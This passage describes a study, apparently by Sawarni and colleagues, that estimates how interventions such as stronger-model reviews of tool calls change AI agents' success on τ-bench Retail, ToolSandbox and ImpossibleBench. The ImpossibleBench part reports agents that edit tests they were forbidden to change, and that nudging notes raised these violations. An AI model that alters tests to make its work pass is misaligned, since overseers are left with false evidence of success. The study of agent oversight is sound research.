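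Simply picking out runs with no later intervention would waste nearly all the data. With ten eligible points still to come, only 1 run in 1,024 has none. The method instead assumes that the effect of an intervention is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether it has already made an error. It then estimates the weights as follows:

1. Subtract the estimated effects of all later interventions from the run's final score.
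2. Subtract the estimated effect of the current intervention, if there was one.
3. Choose the weights so that what remains is unrelated to whether the current intervention took place.

The third step works because the intervention was random. If the remaining scores were still higher after interventions, the weights would have missed part of the effect. When the situations occur in a fixed order, the calculation can start with the last stage and work backwards. The estimate averages over situations that arise under random interventions, which the base policy alone might rarely reach. It can also be wrong if the chosen features leave out something important. A companion estimate, in which later interventions stay random, doesn't assume that the features capture everything important.

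In τ-bench Retail, one of the study's three benchmarks, an agent handles customers' orders. When later reviews were left random, having a stronger model review GPT-5 nano's tool calls improved task success for order cancellations and item changes, but the result for payment changes was unclear. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing all calls that only look up information had an average effect near zero, but reviewing account lookups helped.

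In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points. The estimated gain from reviewing calls to all time and calculation tools was only 1.8 points, and it was uncertain. For tools the agent rarely used, the estimates could be too imprecise to be useful. For example, the estimate for reviewing a conversion from seconds to hours was compatible with both clear harm and clear benefit, whether or not later reviews took place.

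ImpossibleBench gives a coding agent tests that may contradict each other and forbids it to edit them. A note encouraging the agent to edit the tests raised rule violations by 3.3 percentage points when added after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when added after the fifth. No further notes could be added after that, so the 9.4 points measure the effect of a note with none after it, and the estimate doesn't require the model of later effects. Its 95% interval is wide, from 2.9 to 15.9 points.

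Sawarni and colleagues also checked their model-based method against new runs. They used the randomised retail data to predict how much nine rules, such as "review every order lookup", would improve on never reviewing. Then they tried each rule in 456 new episodes. All nine rules improved on never reviewing in both the predictions and the new episodes, and for eight of them the measured gain lay within the predicted 95% interval.
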